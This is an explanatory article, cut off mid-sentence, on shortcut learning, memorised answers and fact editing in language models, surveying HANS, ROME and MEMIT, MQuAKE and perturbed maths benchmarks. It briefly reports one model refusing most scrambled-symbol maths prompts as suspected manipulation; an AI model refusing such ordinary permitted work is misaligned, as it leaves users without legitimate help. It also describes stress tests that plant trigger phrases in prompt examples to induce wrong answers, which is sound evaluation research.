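# Shortcuts and memorised answers in language models: how they limit generalisation and the editing of stored facts

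## What shortcuts, memorised answers and fact edits are

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, and one of its uses is answering questions. It can reach a correct answer in different ways. It may combine the relevant facts or steps. It may follow a *shortcut*, a rule that gives correct answers on familiar data without the reasoning the test was meant to measure, and that fails when the data change. Or it may give a *memorised answer*, recalled from its training text because the question resembles one that appeared there. Someone who sees only the answer cannot tell which of these happened.

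The difference shows when the question or the model changes. New wording can remove the cue that a shortcut depends on, and a small change to a well-known puzzle can make the remembered solution wrong. *Knowledge editing* means changing a chosen fact in a trained model without retraining it, while leaving its other behaviour alone. It is attractive because facts go out of date and retraining is expensive. After an edit that installs a new British Prime Minister, the model's answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too, but often it does not. One possible reason is that the model has memorised the old answer.

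### Shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder test conditions. A decision rule is any mapping from inputs to outputs, and a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers. In a toy example, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the layout changed, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, because it had learned to use the position of the object and ignore its shape.

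At least three rules fitted the training pictures, based on position, shape or the number of white pixels. The pixel count worked because the moons were smaller than the stars. Geirhos and colleagues arrange all possible rules in nested groups. Many rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new items from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut works on both and fails only on systematically different data, where the intended rule still works. Researchers call new items from the same source *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed) and systematically different ones *out-of-distribution*.

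An ordinary benchmark uses i.i.d. items, which is why its score cannot separate a shortcut from the real thing. Write $D$ for the source of the pictures and $y$ for the correct label of picture $x$. If the shape rule and the position rule give the same output for every picture that $D$ can produce, then

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[f_{\text{shape}}(x)=y\right] = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[f_{\text{position}}(x)=y\right].$$

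The two sides would stay equal even with a million more test pictures from $D$, but a few pictures with stars at the top left would make them unequal.

Cues in language are rarely this clear-cut, but they work the same way. BERT, an early language model, scored above chance at picking the correct line of an argument, and Geirhos and colleagues report that detecting the word "not" was enough to do so. When researchers rebuilt the dataset without such surface correlations, performance dropped to chance. Larger datasets do not reliably fix this, because many of the correlations occur naturally. Most photographs of cows show them on grass, so a network that detects grass will label most cow pictures correctly.

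Whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on what somebody intended. Nothing in the star and moon pictures, for example, favoured shape over position. A network that has learned a shortcut still generalises, but it does so using the wrong feature, so its errors on unfamiliar data tend to be systematic.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that researchers should not credit a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result just as well. This rule is sound, but a shortcut explanation also needs evidence. Researchers have to identify the cue and show that the network performs worse without it.

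### Memorised answers

The same paper describes two students, Alice and Bob. Alice spends weeks trying to understand Hannibal's wars, but Bob, who learns the chapter by rote the night before, does better on the multiple-choice exam. Geirhos and colleagues count Bob's method as a kind of shortcut learning. For language models, it is useful to distinguish memorised answers from shortcuts, because a shortcut applies to many questions, including new ones, while a memorised answer applies to only one question or one pair of names. The shortcut "choose the line with *not* in it" can be used on any argument. A model trained on thousands of news stories in which "Carrie Johnson" appears beside "the Prime Minister's wife" can produce her name on cue, but this doesn't help it name the spouse of the French President.

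Shortcuts and memorised answers also pass ordinary tests for different reasons. A shortcut passes because new questions contain the same cue as the old ones. Pure rote memory should fail on new questions, but it passes when the test repeats the training text exactly or nearly. This is a practical concern for language models because developers train them on enormous amounts of text from the web, where many published tests appear with their answers. *Contamination* means that a model's training data contains test questions or their answers. The people running a contaminated test may therefore believe its questions are new to the model when they are not.

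A model has to recall some answers, such as who governs Britain, because they can't be worked out from first principles. Recall becomes a problem when a question requires combining facts or steps and the model recalls the end result directly, because that result stays the same even when one of the facts or steps changes.

Shortcuts and memorised answers therefore need different probes. An experimenter can expose a shortcut by breaking the link between the cue and the correct answer, and a memorised answer by keeping the question familiar while changing whatever determines the correct answer. Geirhos and colleagues say any out-of-distribution test should have a clear shift in the data and a well-defined intended solution, and should be difficult for most current models. But when researchers choose a test because models fail it, the results are good evidence that the weakness exists and poor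 evidence of how often it matters in ordinary use.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The model answers questions by the same process. For example, given "The Space Needle is located in the city of", a model that has stored the fact assigns a high probability to "Seattle".

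The models in question are transformers, which consist of a stack of *layers*. For each token the model keeps a long list of numbers, the *hidden state*, and every layer adds something to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}.$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a_i^{(l)}$ comes from *attention*, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The term $m_i^{(l)}$ comes from the *feed-forward block*, a small two-layer network that works on one token's state at a time. After the last layer, the hidden state of the final token determines the probabilities for the next word. The *weights* are the numbers inside these components. Training sets their values, and editing methods change them.

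Editing research focuses mostly on feed-forward blocks because of an experiment in the same paper. The researchers ran 1,000 factual prompts through GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, first normally and then with random noise added to the subject's name. The noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then repeated the noisy run but restored a single hidden state to its value from the normal run. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15, brought back 8.7 points. At that token, feed-forward contributions accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6.

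Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers behave like a lookup, taking in a representation of the subject and returning stored properties of it. Their experiment shows that restoring the state in those blocks is enough to recover much of the answer, but not that the fact is stored only there. Every statement in the sample was a single fact, so the experiment did not test answers that depend on linking several facts.

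### Single facts and chains of facts

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson). One such triple is a *single-hop fact*. A *multi-hop question* needs two or more of them, with the object of each fact serving as the subject of the next. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQUAKE*, build this one from two facts:

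- (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson)
- (Boris Johnson, spouse, Carrie Johnson)

Answering the two-hop question "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" requires combining two facts. Boris Johnson is the *bridge entity*, the intermediate answer that links them. His name appears in neither the question nor the final answer.

A model can get from one end of the chain to the other in several ways. It can write out the intermediate step, stating that the Prime Minister is Boris Johnson and then that his wife is Carrie Johnson. Written steps before the final answer are called a *chain of thought*. The model can also combine the two facts inside its layers without writing the intermediate step, which researchers call latent reasoning. Or it can skip the intermediate step entirely. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing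 of Large Language Models*, describe this as treating the chain of relations as one composite relation, so that the model in effect stores (United Kingdom, spouse of the head of government, Carrie Johnson) as a single fact. They call this direct link a factual shortcut, but it is a memorised answer because it connects only one pair of names.

While Johnson holds office, every route gives the answer "Carrie Johnson", so we can't tell from the answer which route the model took, just as we couldn't tell from a star at the top right whether a model was using shape or position.

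### What an edit should change

Prime Ministers do not stay long, which makes the example a useful one. Zhong and colleagues edited Johnson into Rishi Sunak, and that answer is out of date as well: Andy Burnham arrived at 10 Downing Street as Prime Minister on 20 July 2026 with his wife, Marie-France van Heel, as Cleary and Sutherland (2026) report in *Meet Marie-France van Heel, Wife of Britain's New Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. Take a model whose training text dates from Johnson's time in office, and suppose somebody wants to bring it up to date with one edit:

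(United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson → Andy Burnham)

The new object, Andy Burnham, is the *edit target*. Some of the model's answers should now change, and others should stay the same.

| Question | Before the edit | After a successful edit |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the Prime Minister of the United Kingdom? | Boris Johnson | Andy Burnham |
| Who heads the British government? | Boris Johnson | Andy Burnham |
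| Who is married to the British Prime Minister? | Carrie Johnson | Marie-France van Heel |
| At which university did the British Prime Minister study? | Oxford | Cambridge |
| Which office does Andy Burnham hold? | Mayor of Greater Manchester | Prime Minister |
| Who is married to Boris Johnson? | Carrie Johnson | Carrie Johnson |
| Who is married to Andy Burnham? | Marie-France van Heel | Marie-France van Heel |
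| Where is the Prime Minister's official residence? | 10 Downing Street | 10 Downing Street |
| Who is the President of France? | Emmanuel Macron | Emmanuel Macron |

The spouse question tests the edit only if the model has already stored the fact that Burnham is married to van Heel, because the edit supplies just the new bridge. If the model has not stored that fact, a wrong answer reflects a gap in its knowledge and is not evidence against the edit.

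The question about Burnham's office is harder than it looks because it reverses the edited fact. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their method's edits work in only one direction. In their example, "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. A triple also has no place for a date. The right answer to "Who was Prime Minister in April 2021?" is still Boris Johnson, but nothing in the edit distinguishes that question from the one about today.

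### How editing methods work

Editing methods fall into three families, which Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) set out in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*.

*Locate-then-edit* methods find the layers where a model recalls a fact and change the weights there. ROME, from Meng and colleagues, rewrites one feed-forward layer to insert one fact. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) presents MEMIT, which spreads thousands of new facts over several layers. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a projection that keeps the change from disturbing facts that should stay the same.

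*Trained editors*, such as MEND and RLEdit, use a second network trained in advance to predict the weight change an edit requires.

*External memories* leave the model's original weights unchanged and keep the new facts in a separate store, which the system checks when it receives a question.

Not everyone accepts external memories as editing. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, class those that retrieve text from an outside knowledge base as retrieval. They also write down the general goal of changing a model's weights to edit a fact:

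$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\left(\sum_{i}\mathcal{L}_1\big(f_\theta(x_i^*),\,y_i^*\big) + \lambda\sum_{j}\mathcal{L}_2\big(f_\theta(x_j),\,y_j\big)\right)$$

The method seeks weights $\theta$ that keep two kinds of error small. The $\mathcal{L}_1$ terms measure how far the model is from giving the edit target $y_i^*$ to the edit prompt $x_i^*$, here "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is". The $\mathcal{L}_2$ terms measure how far it has moved from its earlier predictions $y_j$ on a sample of background text, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. No term measures whether the model also updates facts that follow from the edit. If the background sample includes a sentence about the Prime Minister's wife, the $\mathcal{L}_2$ terms favour keeping the old name.

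### How researchers score an edit

Three scores have become standard for fact edits. *Efficacy* measures whether the edited model gives the new answer to the prompt used in the edit. *Generalisation* measures whether it still does so when the prompt is reworded. *Specificity* measures whether answers about other subjects stay the same. The best specificity tests ask about closely related subjects, since an edit is most likely to change those answers by mistake. For example, in the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues take an edit that makes Michael Jordan a baseball player and ask which sport Kobe Bryant plays.

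The exact definitions vary, and some are lenient. For CounterFact, a set of 21,919 deliberately false facts that accompanied ROME, Meng and colleagues compare just two probabilities, that of the target $o^*$ and that of the original answer $o^c$:

- efficacy is the share of edits after which $P(o^*) > P(o^c)$ on the edit prompt;
- generalisation is the same share on paraphrases;
- specificity is the share of prompts about neighbouring subjects, for which $o^c$ is still correct, where $P(o^c) > P(o^*)$.

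An edit passes the efficacy test if the model rates the target as more probable than the old answer, even if some other answer is more probable still. On zsRE, another common test set, the same researchers are stricter and require the target to be the model's top prediction.

Editing looks close to solved by the CounterFact measures. With GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100.0% on efficacy, 96.4% on generalisation and 75.4% on specificity, only 2.7 points below the unedited model's specificity of 78.1%. Fang and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make 2,000 edits in sequence to Llama 3, an open model from Meta, and scored 98.9%, 94.2% and 67.9% on the same measures. Specificity had been 89.5% before these edits, so they did affect other facts, but nearly all the new facts were in place and survived rewording.

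The Burnham edit gets a perfect score on the same three tests. The model completes "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is" with Andy Burnham (efficacy), gives his name when asked who heads the British government (generalisation), and still names Macron as President of France (specificity). None of these tests checks whether the model also updates facts that depend on the edit, such as who the Prime Minister's wife is.

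Suppose the model had stored the direct association between the British Prime Minister's spouse and Carrie Johnson. The edit changed who the model names as the United Kingdom's head of government, but the direct association does not depend on that fact, so it can survive the edit. The model will then name Burnham as Prime Minister in one answer and Carrie Johnson as the Prime Minister's wife in the next, while all three scores remain at 100%.

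Zhong and colleagues, who built the MQuAKE benchmark from chains like this one, found that editing methods that worked well on paraphrases failed on most multi-hop questions. An old answer doesn't prove that the model skipped the bridge. The model may have used the bridge but recalled Johnson, because the edit worked for direct questions about the Prime Minister but not for a question that mentions the office only as a step towards another fact.

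## Word-overlap cues in tests of sentence entailment

The best-documented shortcuts in language models come from *natural language inference*, a task in which a model reads two sentences, the *premise* and the *hypothesis*, and judges whether the second follows from the first. The model labels the pair *entailment* if the premise makes the hypothesis true, *contradiction* if it makes it false, and *neutral* if it leaves the matter open. For example, the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock" entails that at least three people are on the dock. The hypothesis that she is providing for her family is neutral, because the premise neither establishes it nor rules it out.

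### How the cues got into the data

Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI and MultiNLI, the two large datasets that dominated the field. Each worker received a premise and wrote three sentences, one for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) showed in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that the workers' ways of saving effort left patterns in the hypotheses. An easy way to contradict a sentence is to add "not", and an easy way to write an entailed one is to delete a few words or replace "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have made this worse. SNLI's sample answer turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors", and both words became typical of entailed hypotheses.

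In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contained only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. The three labels are about equally common, so roughly 96% of hypotheses with complete overlap were entailed. Negation words such as "no" or "never" were a cue against entailment. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) describes a MultiNLI training split in which only 1,521 of 206,175 pairs were entailments with a negation word.

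To measure how well these traces predicted the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it had no way to judge entailment. It still labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, where always giving the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI it reached 53.9%, against 35.4%. The problem also affected other datasets. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites an experiment in which hypothesis-only models beat the most common label on six of ten datasets.

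Real systems did much better on the pairs that this classifier had got right. DIIN, the best of the three that Gururangan and colleagues retrained, scored 93.4% on those SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the rest. The second score is far above chance, so DIIN had learned more than the cues. Removing the easy pairs would not have fixed the data, because removing every contradiction that contains "no" would make the word a cue for the other two labels.

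*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) offers some evidence against reliance on shortcuts. BERT and two similar models scored about 35% on MultiNLI when the researchers removed the premise, no better than always choosing the most common label. But the models had trained on complete pairs, so a missing premise was unfamiliar input. The result shows that they didn't answer from the hypothesis alone in that situation, but not how much a negation word affects their answers when the premise is present. It also can't show whether they rely on word overlap, which takes two sentences to detect.

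### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test for the overlap cue and called it HANS. They suspected that models trained on MultiNLI were following one or more of three rules, or *heuristics*:

- *lexical overlap*: a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words;
- *subsequence*: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words;
- *constituent*: a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it, such as a clause.

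Each rule is a special case of the one above it. In MultiNLI, pairs that fit the three rules far outnumbered pairs that broke them, so learning the rules would help a model predict the labels. For each rule, the table gives these counts, a pair on which the rule fails, and the accuracy of BERT, the strongest model that McCoy and colleagues tested.

| Rule | Premise → hypothesis that does not follow | MultiNLI pairs for / against | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where the rule is wrong |
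|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 / 261 | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 1,274 / 72 | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 1,004 / 58 | 98% | 16% |

In 133 of the 261 counterexamples, the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could fit these by keeping the overlap rule and adding a second rule for negation, so the counterexamples did less to discourage the overlap rule than their number suggests.

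McCoy and colleagues generated the 30,000 sentence pairs in HANS from templates. The rules give the correct label for half of the pairs, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. They took care to make every sentence plausible and used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI in the relevant constructions. They also merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label, because the difference was often unclear for these sentences.

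BERT scored 84% on the standard MultiNLI test, and the three other models scored between 67% and 77%. None of the four got more than 16% right on any group of HANS pairs where the rule was wrong. Random guessing would get about half of these pairs right, so a model that scores 4% must be making consistent errors.

The rules don't describe BERT's behaviour perfectly. It scored 50% on sentences with clauses introduced by words like "if" and "unless", but 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". Other experiments had already shown that BERT could tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore attributed the failures mostly to the training data, which did little to train BERT to use grammatical information when judging entailment.

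Human results help to show whether the sentences are simply hard. Crowd workers found them harder than MultiNLI, with 76% correct, although three linguists averaged 97%. The workers' errors were spread evenly across both kinds of pair (75% correct where the hypothesis followed, 77% where it did not), so the overlap rules can't explain those errors. The workers' percentages exclude the 105 of 200 who failed simple control questions.

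These results are dated because the four models learned the task from MultiNLI, whereas users of a current large model normally just describe the task in a prompt. Such a model may still have learned cues from its training text, and it may also pick them up from the prompt.

### Cues planted in the prompt

A common way to give a language model a new task is *in-context learning*, which means putting a few solved examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested whether models would pick up a shortcut from such examples. They had models label reviews as positive or negative, and left out entailment because models of the time performed poorly on it with in-context learning.

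Every example in the prompt with one chosen label contained a trigger, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." A model could therefore predict the label from either the opinion in the review or the trigger. At test time, the trigger appeared in reviews with the opposite label, so a model that relied on it would be wrong. With the word trigger, GPT-2 large's accuracy on one set of film reviews fell from 63.5% to 22.0%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

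To check whether the trigger lowered accuracy merely by corrupting the text, Tang and colleagues kept it in the prompt and tested on clean reviews. Accuracy changed by less than 7 points, and sometimes rose. In another test, a trigger in just one of eight examples caused a large drop. Following the trigger isn't unreasonable, though, because, as with the stars and moons, nothing in the examples favours the rule the experimenters intended.

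Tang and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more prone to such shortcuts. Their figures support this only in part. Averaged over the three review datasets, the trigger word lowered the scores of the open OPT models with 1.3, 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion weights by 9.9, 6.1, 8.8 and 20.2 points respectively, so the trend depends on the largest model. With the trigger sentence, the losses were 29.7, 34.4, 31.0 and 33.2 points, with no trend. When the task was to pick out a film director's name and the trigger word surrounded an actor's name instead, the smallest OPT model lost 15.6 points and the largest 6.6. GPT-2 fits the claim better, but its smaller version was at chance on reviews even without a trigger, so its small losses with the trigger word are poor evidence of resistance.

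### Six shortcuts in larger models

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, went back to entailment with bigger models, including GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA 2. They drew 3,000 ordinary pairs from MultiNLI and 3,000 pairs for each of the three HANS rules. They then made three more test sets by altering the ordinary pairs:

- *negation*: they added a truism with a negation word, such as "and green is not red", to the hypothesis;
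- *position*: they repeated a phrase like "red is red" five times at the start or end of a sentence;
- *style*: they ran the premise through a program that rewrites text in the style of the Bible.

The first two changes should leave the correct label alone. If $q$ is the original sentence and $s$ is a statement that is always true, then

$$q \land s \equiv q,$$

so whatever followed before still follows.

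Tested with no examples in the prompt, GPT-4 mostly did not follow the overlap rules. On the non-entailed pairs, it scored 100% for lexical overlap, 73.5% for subsequence and 80.0% for constituent, compared with BERT's 16%, 4% and 16%. The other changes lowered its accuracy much more, from 85.6% on the ordinary pairs to 54.3% with the added negation, 67.4% with the repeated phrases and 70.0% with the biblical premises.

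Not all of these losses come from shortcuts in the sense used so far. GPT-4 answered "contradiction" more often under the negation change, as expected if it relied on negation as a cue. "Red is red" doesn't favour any particular label, so a model that does worse when it appears is more likely distracted than following a cue. The biblical rewriting could also have changed the meaning of some sentences.

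The effect of model size is clearest for the constituent rule. The table shows accuracy under three ways of prompting, on pairs where that rule gives the wrong answer.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after three examples | Written steps, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion weights | 25.4% | 33.1% | 34.1% |
| LLaMA 2, 13 billion | 0.8% | 12.1% | 41.7% |
| LLaMA 2, 70 billion | 34.9% | 1.6% | 25.3% |
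| LLaMA 3, 8 billion | 40.1% | not tested | 68.6% |
| LLaMA 3, 70 billion | 11.1% | not tested | 71.6% |
| GPT-4 | 80.0% | 92.0% | 94.0% |

Yuan and colleagues report that larger models rely on shortcuts more when they answer directly. This was true of LLaMA 3 and very clearly true of LLaMA 2 with examples in the prompt, where the largest model labelled nearly every HANS pair an entailment. Without examples, the middle-sized LLaMA 2 did worst. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, was the least affected by word overlap, so size alone does not determine how much a model relies on it.

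The examples themselves seem to cause some of the errors. When GPT-3.5 was given three examples from MultiNLI, its accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs fell from 83.8% to 38.7%. With examples from the shortcut test sets instead, its accuracy was 90.3%. Writing out their reasoning helped most models, often a great deal, but it lowered GPT-4's accuracy on non-entailed subsequence pairs from 73.5% to 61.3%.

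### Current models

Research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly moved on to other surface features. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that models rely on links between sentence structure and topic, so the form of a question can affect the answer independently of its meaning. The paper calls its GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because it could not confirm that these models had trained on the dataset containing the links. It did not test reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering.

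*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) stays with entailment and deletes words from the test sentences. A model that works out what the sentences mean should suffer badly when all the nouns disappear. One that depends on cues such as negation words should suffer less. The measure is the share of above-chance accuracy that remains:

$$R = \frac{\text{accuracy after deletion} - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy before deletion} - \text{chance}}$$

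On MultiNLI without nouns, GPT-4o kept 56%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49% and Mistral Large 3 36%. RoBERTa, an older model trained directly on MultiNLI, kept 72%. On ANLI, another set of entailment pairs, the four models kept between 23% and 26%.

RoBERTa's figure is high on the dataset it trained on, as we would expect if it had learned that dataset's cues. The figures for the large models are harder to interpret, because some pairs remain solvable without their nouns, and a model that met the public test pairs in training might recognise a damaged one, just as it might recognise an altered maths problem. The result also depends on the scoring method. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's figure is 49% after correcting for a model's tendency to favour one answer, but would be 22% with plain accuracy.

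*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a cleaner design, although it tests everyday decisions, not entailment. It grew out of a question that spread online in February 2026, "The car wash is 50 metres away, so should I walk or drive?" Many models recommended walking because the distance is short, overlooking that the car has to be there. But answering "drive" doesn't prove that a model understands this, since it could habitually choose the cautious option.

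Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ in one fact. Moving a couch might require a vehicle, for example, where moving a lamp would not. If $p_A$ is how often a model picks the demanding option when the constraint applies, and $p_R$ how often it picks that option when the constraint is gone, then

$$S = p_A - p_R.$$

A model that always picks the demanding option has a perfect $p_A$ but an $S$ of zero. Claude Opus 4.6 had a $p_A$ of 1.00, but it also chose the demanding option in 18% of the trials where nothing called for it, so its $S$ was 0.82. GPT-5.4 had an $S$ of 0.61 and Llama 4 Scout 0.41. Human raters scored 0.87, but that figure is inflated because the same ratings were also used to choose which questions to keep. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 0.88, matched them. All ten models scored higher on the ordinary one-sided test than on the paired one.

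In a separate experiment with seven open models, six preferred walking to the car wash under every phrasing, and the strength of that preference did not rise or fall steadily with model size.

None of these figures comes from rerunning HANS. The overlap rules that McCoy and colleagues described already fit GPT-4 poorly in 2024. The evidence suggests that newer models depend on surface cues less strongly and in more varied ways: they take in the deciding fact, but a surface cue still leads them to some wrong answers.

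### Training a model to ignore the cue

The most direct remedy is to add training examples that break the rule. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-style pairs to MultiNLI's 392,702, and BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS. It might have just learned the templates, so they repeated the training with some templates held back. BERT handled subject and object swaps perfectly without having seen any, but got 0% on passives that entailed the hypothesis. The training data had included only passives that didn't, and BERT had apparently learned a new shortcut from them. On an outside set of sentence comparisons where the right answer was "does not follow", accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

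Other methods leave the data alone and change how much each example counts. In *sample re-weighting*, researchers first train a small model that sees only the cue, such as how many words the two sentences share. If $p_b$ is the probability that this model gives to the correct label, the main model's error on that pair counts with weight

$$w = 1 - p_b.$$

A pair that the cue model gets right with 90% confidence has a tenth of its normal weight. A pair that it gets badly wrong keeps almost all of its weight, so the main model learns mostly from pairs whose labels the cue does not predict.

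Both approaches have the same limitation: somebody has to know the cue in advance. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MiMu*, try to avoid this by training two copies of a model in turn. They start from the observation that a model using a shortcut tends to be overconfident, so the first copy minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_c \sum_{k}(\hat{y}_k - y_k)^2 - \sum_{k} y_k \log \hat{y}_k .$$

Here $\hat{y}_k$ is the probability the model gives to label $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The second sum is the ordinary training error. The first sum adds a penalty for confident mistakes, and $\lambda_c$ sets its strength. The second copy learns from the correct labels and from the first copy's probabilities, while the method hides a random 10–20% of the positions the second copy attends to. This makes it harder for the second copy to depend on the same few words every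 time.

MiMu raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to 70.7% but lowered it by one point on the main MultiNLI test. Sample re-weighting reached 69.2% on HANS, slightly less than MiMu, and needed hand-made features for word overlap. Even 70.7% is modest, since answering "entailment" every time gives 50%. On PAWS, a paraphrase test made of sentence pairs with high word overlap, MiMu raised accuracy on pairs with different meanings from 23.2% to 54.6% but lowered accuracy on true paraphrases from 85.2% to 69.8%. Much of this change looks like a shift away from answering "same" and not simply a removal of the bias.

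The objection about prior knowledge also applies in part to MiMu. Zhao and colleagues found that hiding the wrong share of positions hurts accuracy on shifted data. Someone who doesn't know the cue has no shifted data to use in choosing that share.

*UNMASK* (2026) searches for the cues automatically, then trains the model against them. In its experiments, BERT's score rose from 52.4% to 63.8% on HANS and from 9.5% to 54.3% on the non-entailed overlap pairs, while falling about one point on MultiNLI. A simpler search for single telltale words reached 40.1% on those pairs, but in only one run. The 54.3% is an average over three training runs with a standard deviation of nearly 19 points, so a single run could produce a much smaller gain.

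## Familiar questions changed so that the remembered answer is wrong

Researchers test for memorised answers, as opposed to reliance on cues such as word overlap, by keeping a question recognisable but changing a detail so that the original answer is wrong. They mostly use maths problems, because they can work out the new answer after changing a number or a condition. The original problems are also public, often with solutions, so a model's training data may well include them. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) call the weakness that these tests look for a *robustness* issue, meaning that a model seems to do a task adequately but does worse when the task changes slightly.

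### Three ways to change a question

Here is an invented problem: "A baker puts 6 rolls on each of 4 trays and then sells 5 rolls. How many are left?" The answer is 6 × 4 − 5 = 19. There are at least three ways to change the question.

| Change | New question | Right answer | Does the remembered answer (19) still work? | Does the remembered method (multiply, then subtract) still work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
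| Rewording | Four trays held six rolls each until the baker sold five rolls. How many rolls does he still have? | 19 | Yes | Yes |
| New numbers | A baker puts 8 rolls on each of 3 trays and then sells 7 rolls. How many are left? | 17 | No | Yes |
| Changed condition | A baker spreads 6 rolls over 4 trays and then sells 5 rolls. How many are left? | 1 | No | No |

Rewording the problem can expose a model that depends on the exact wording, but not one that recognises the problem and recalls the answer 19, because 19 is still right. Changing the numbers can expose a recalled answer, but not a recalled method. Whether recalling a method is a fault is debatable, since schools spend years teaching methods. Changing the condition tests whether the model checks that the method applies.

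### New wording

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) rewrote the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, a demanding American school competition, in 13 ways that left the mathematics unchanged. The mild versions are fairly close to rewording. One inserts "not not" before numbers and adjectives, and another swaps words for their opposites, so that "most" stands for "least". The severe versions are more like ciphers. They reverse the letters of each word, alternate two problems letter by letter, or write the text in a zigzag across a grid. The prompt explains how to recover the original text in every version except "not not", which needs no explanation.

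GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. The drops were much larger for *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, at 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, but Golikov and colleagues attribute this to refusals. The model declined most prompts that involved rearranged symbols, possibly because its safety filters flagged them as attempts at manipulation, so the drop doesn't measure its mathematical ability.

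The open-weight models' results probably reflect trouble reading the altered text more than trouble reasoning. All the models coped fairly well when only words changed, but the open-weight ones did much worse when letters moved, as we'd expect of systems that read text in tokens and rarely see single letters. Gemini scored 99% and Qwen3 16% on the AIME 2024 problems written in rows that run alternately forwards and backwards. With the same text in columns, they scored 65% and about 1%. Unscrambling also uses up tokens, and the researchers counted any answer that reached the limit of 32,000 tokens as wrong. In a separate experiment, models solved several ordinary problems in a row, and the open-weight ones did worse on the last problem even though its wording was unchanged. A fall of 47% or 53% is therefore a poor guide to how well a model answers a question that somebody asks in their own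 words.

GPT-5.4's small drop in score is good evidence that its ability to solve mathematics problems doesn't depend on their usual layout. It is weak evidence against memorised answers, because the answers did not change and a model could still unscramble a problem, recognise it and recall the solution.

### New numbers

GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school word problems, was for years the standard test of arithmetic reasoning. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues turned some of its problems into templates, so that a program could change the names and numbers and recompute the answer. They used the resulting benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, to test whether high scores on GSM8K reflected stable reasoning or familiarity with particular questions. Writing and checking such templates takes manual work.

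Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, automated the procedure. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the question asks for the total. A language model first turns this into a formula,

$$f(a, d) = a + \frac{a}{d},$$

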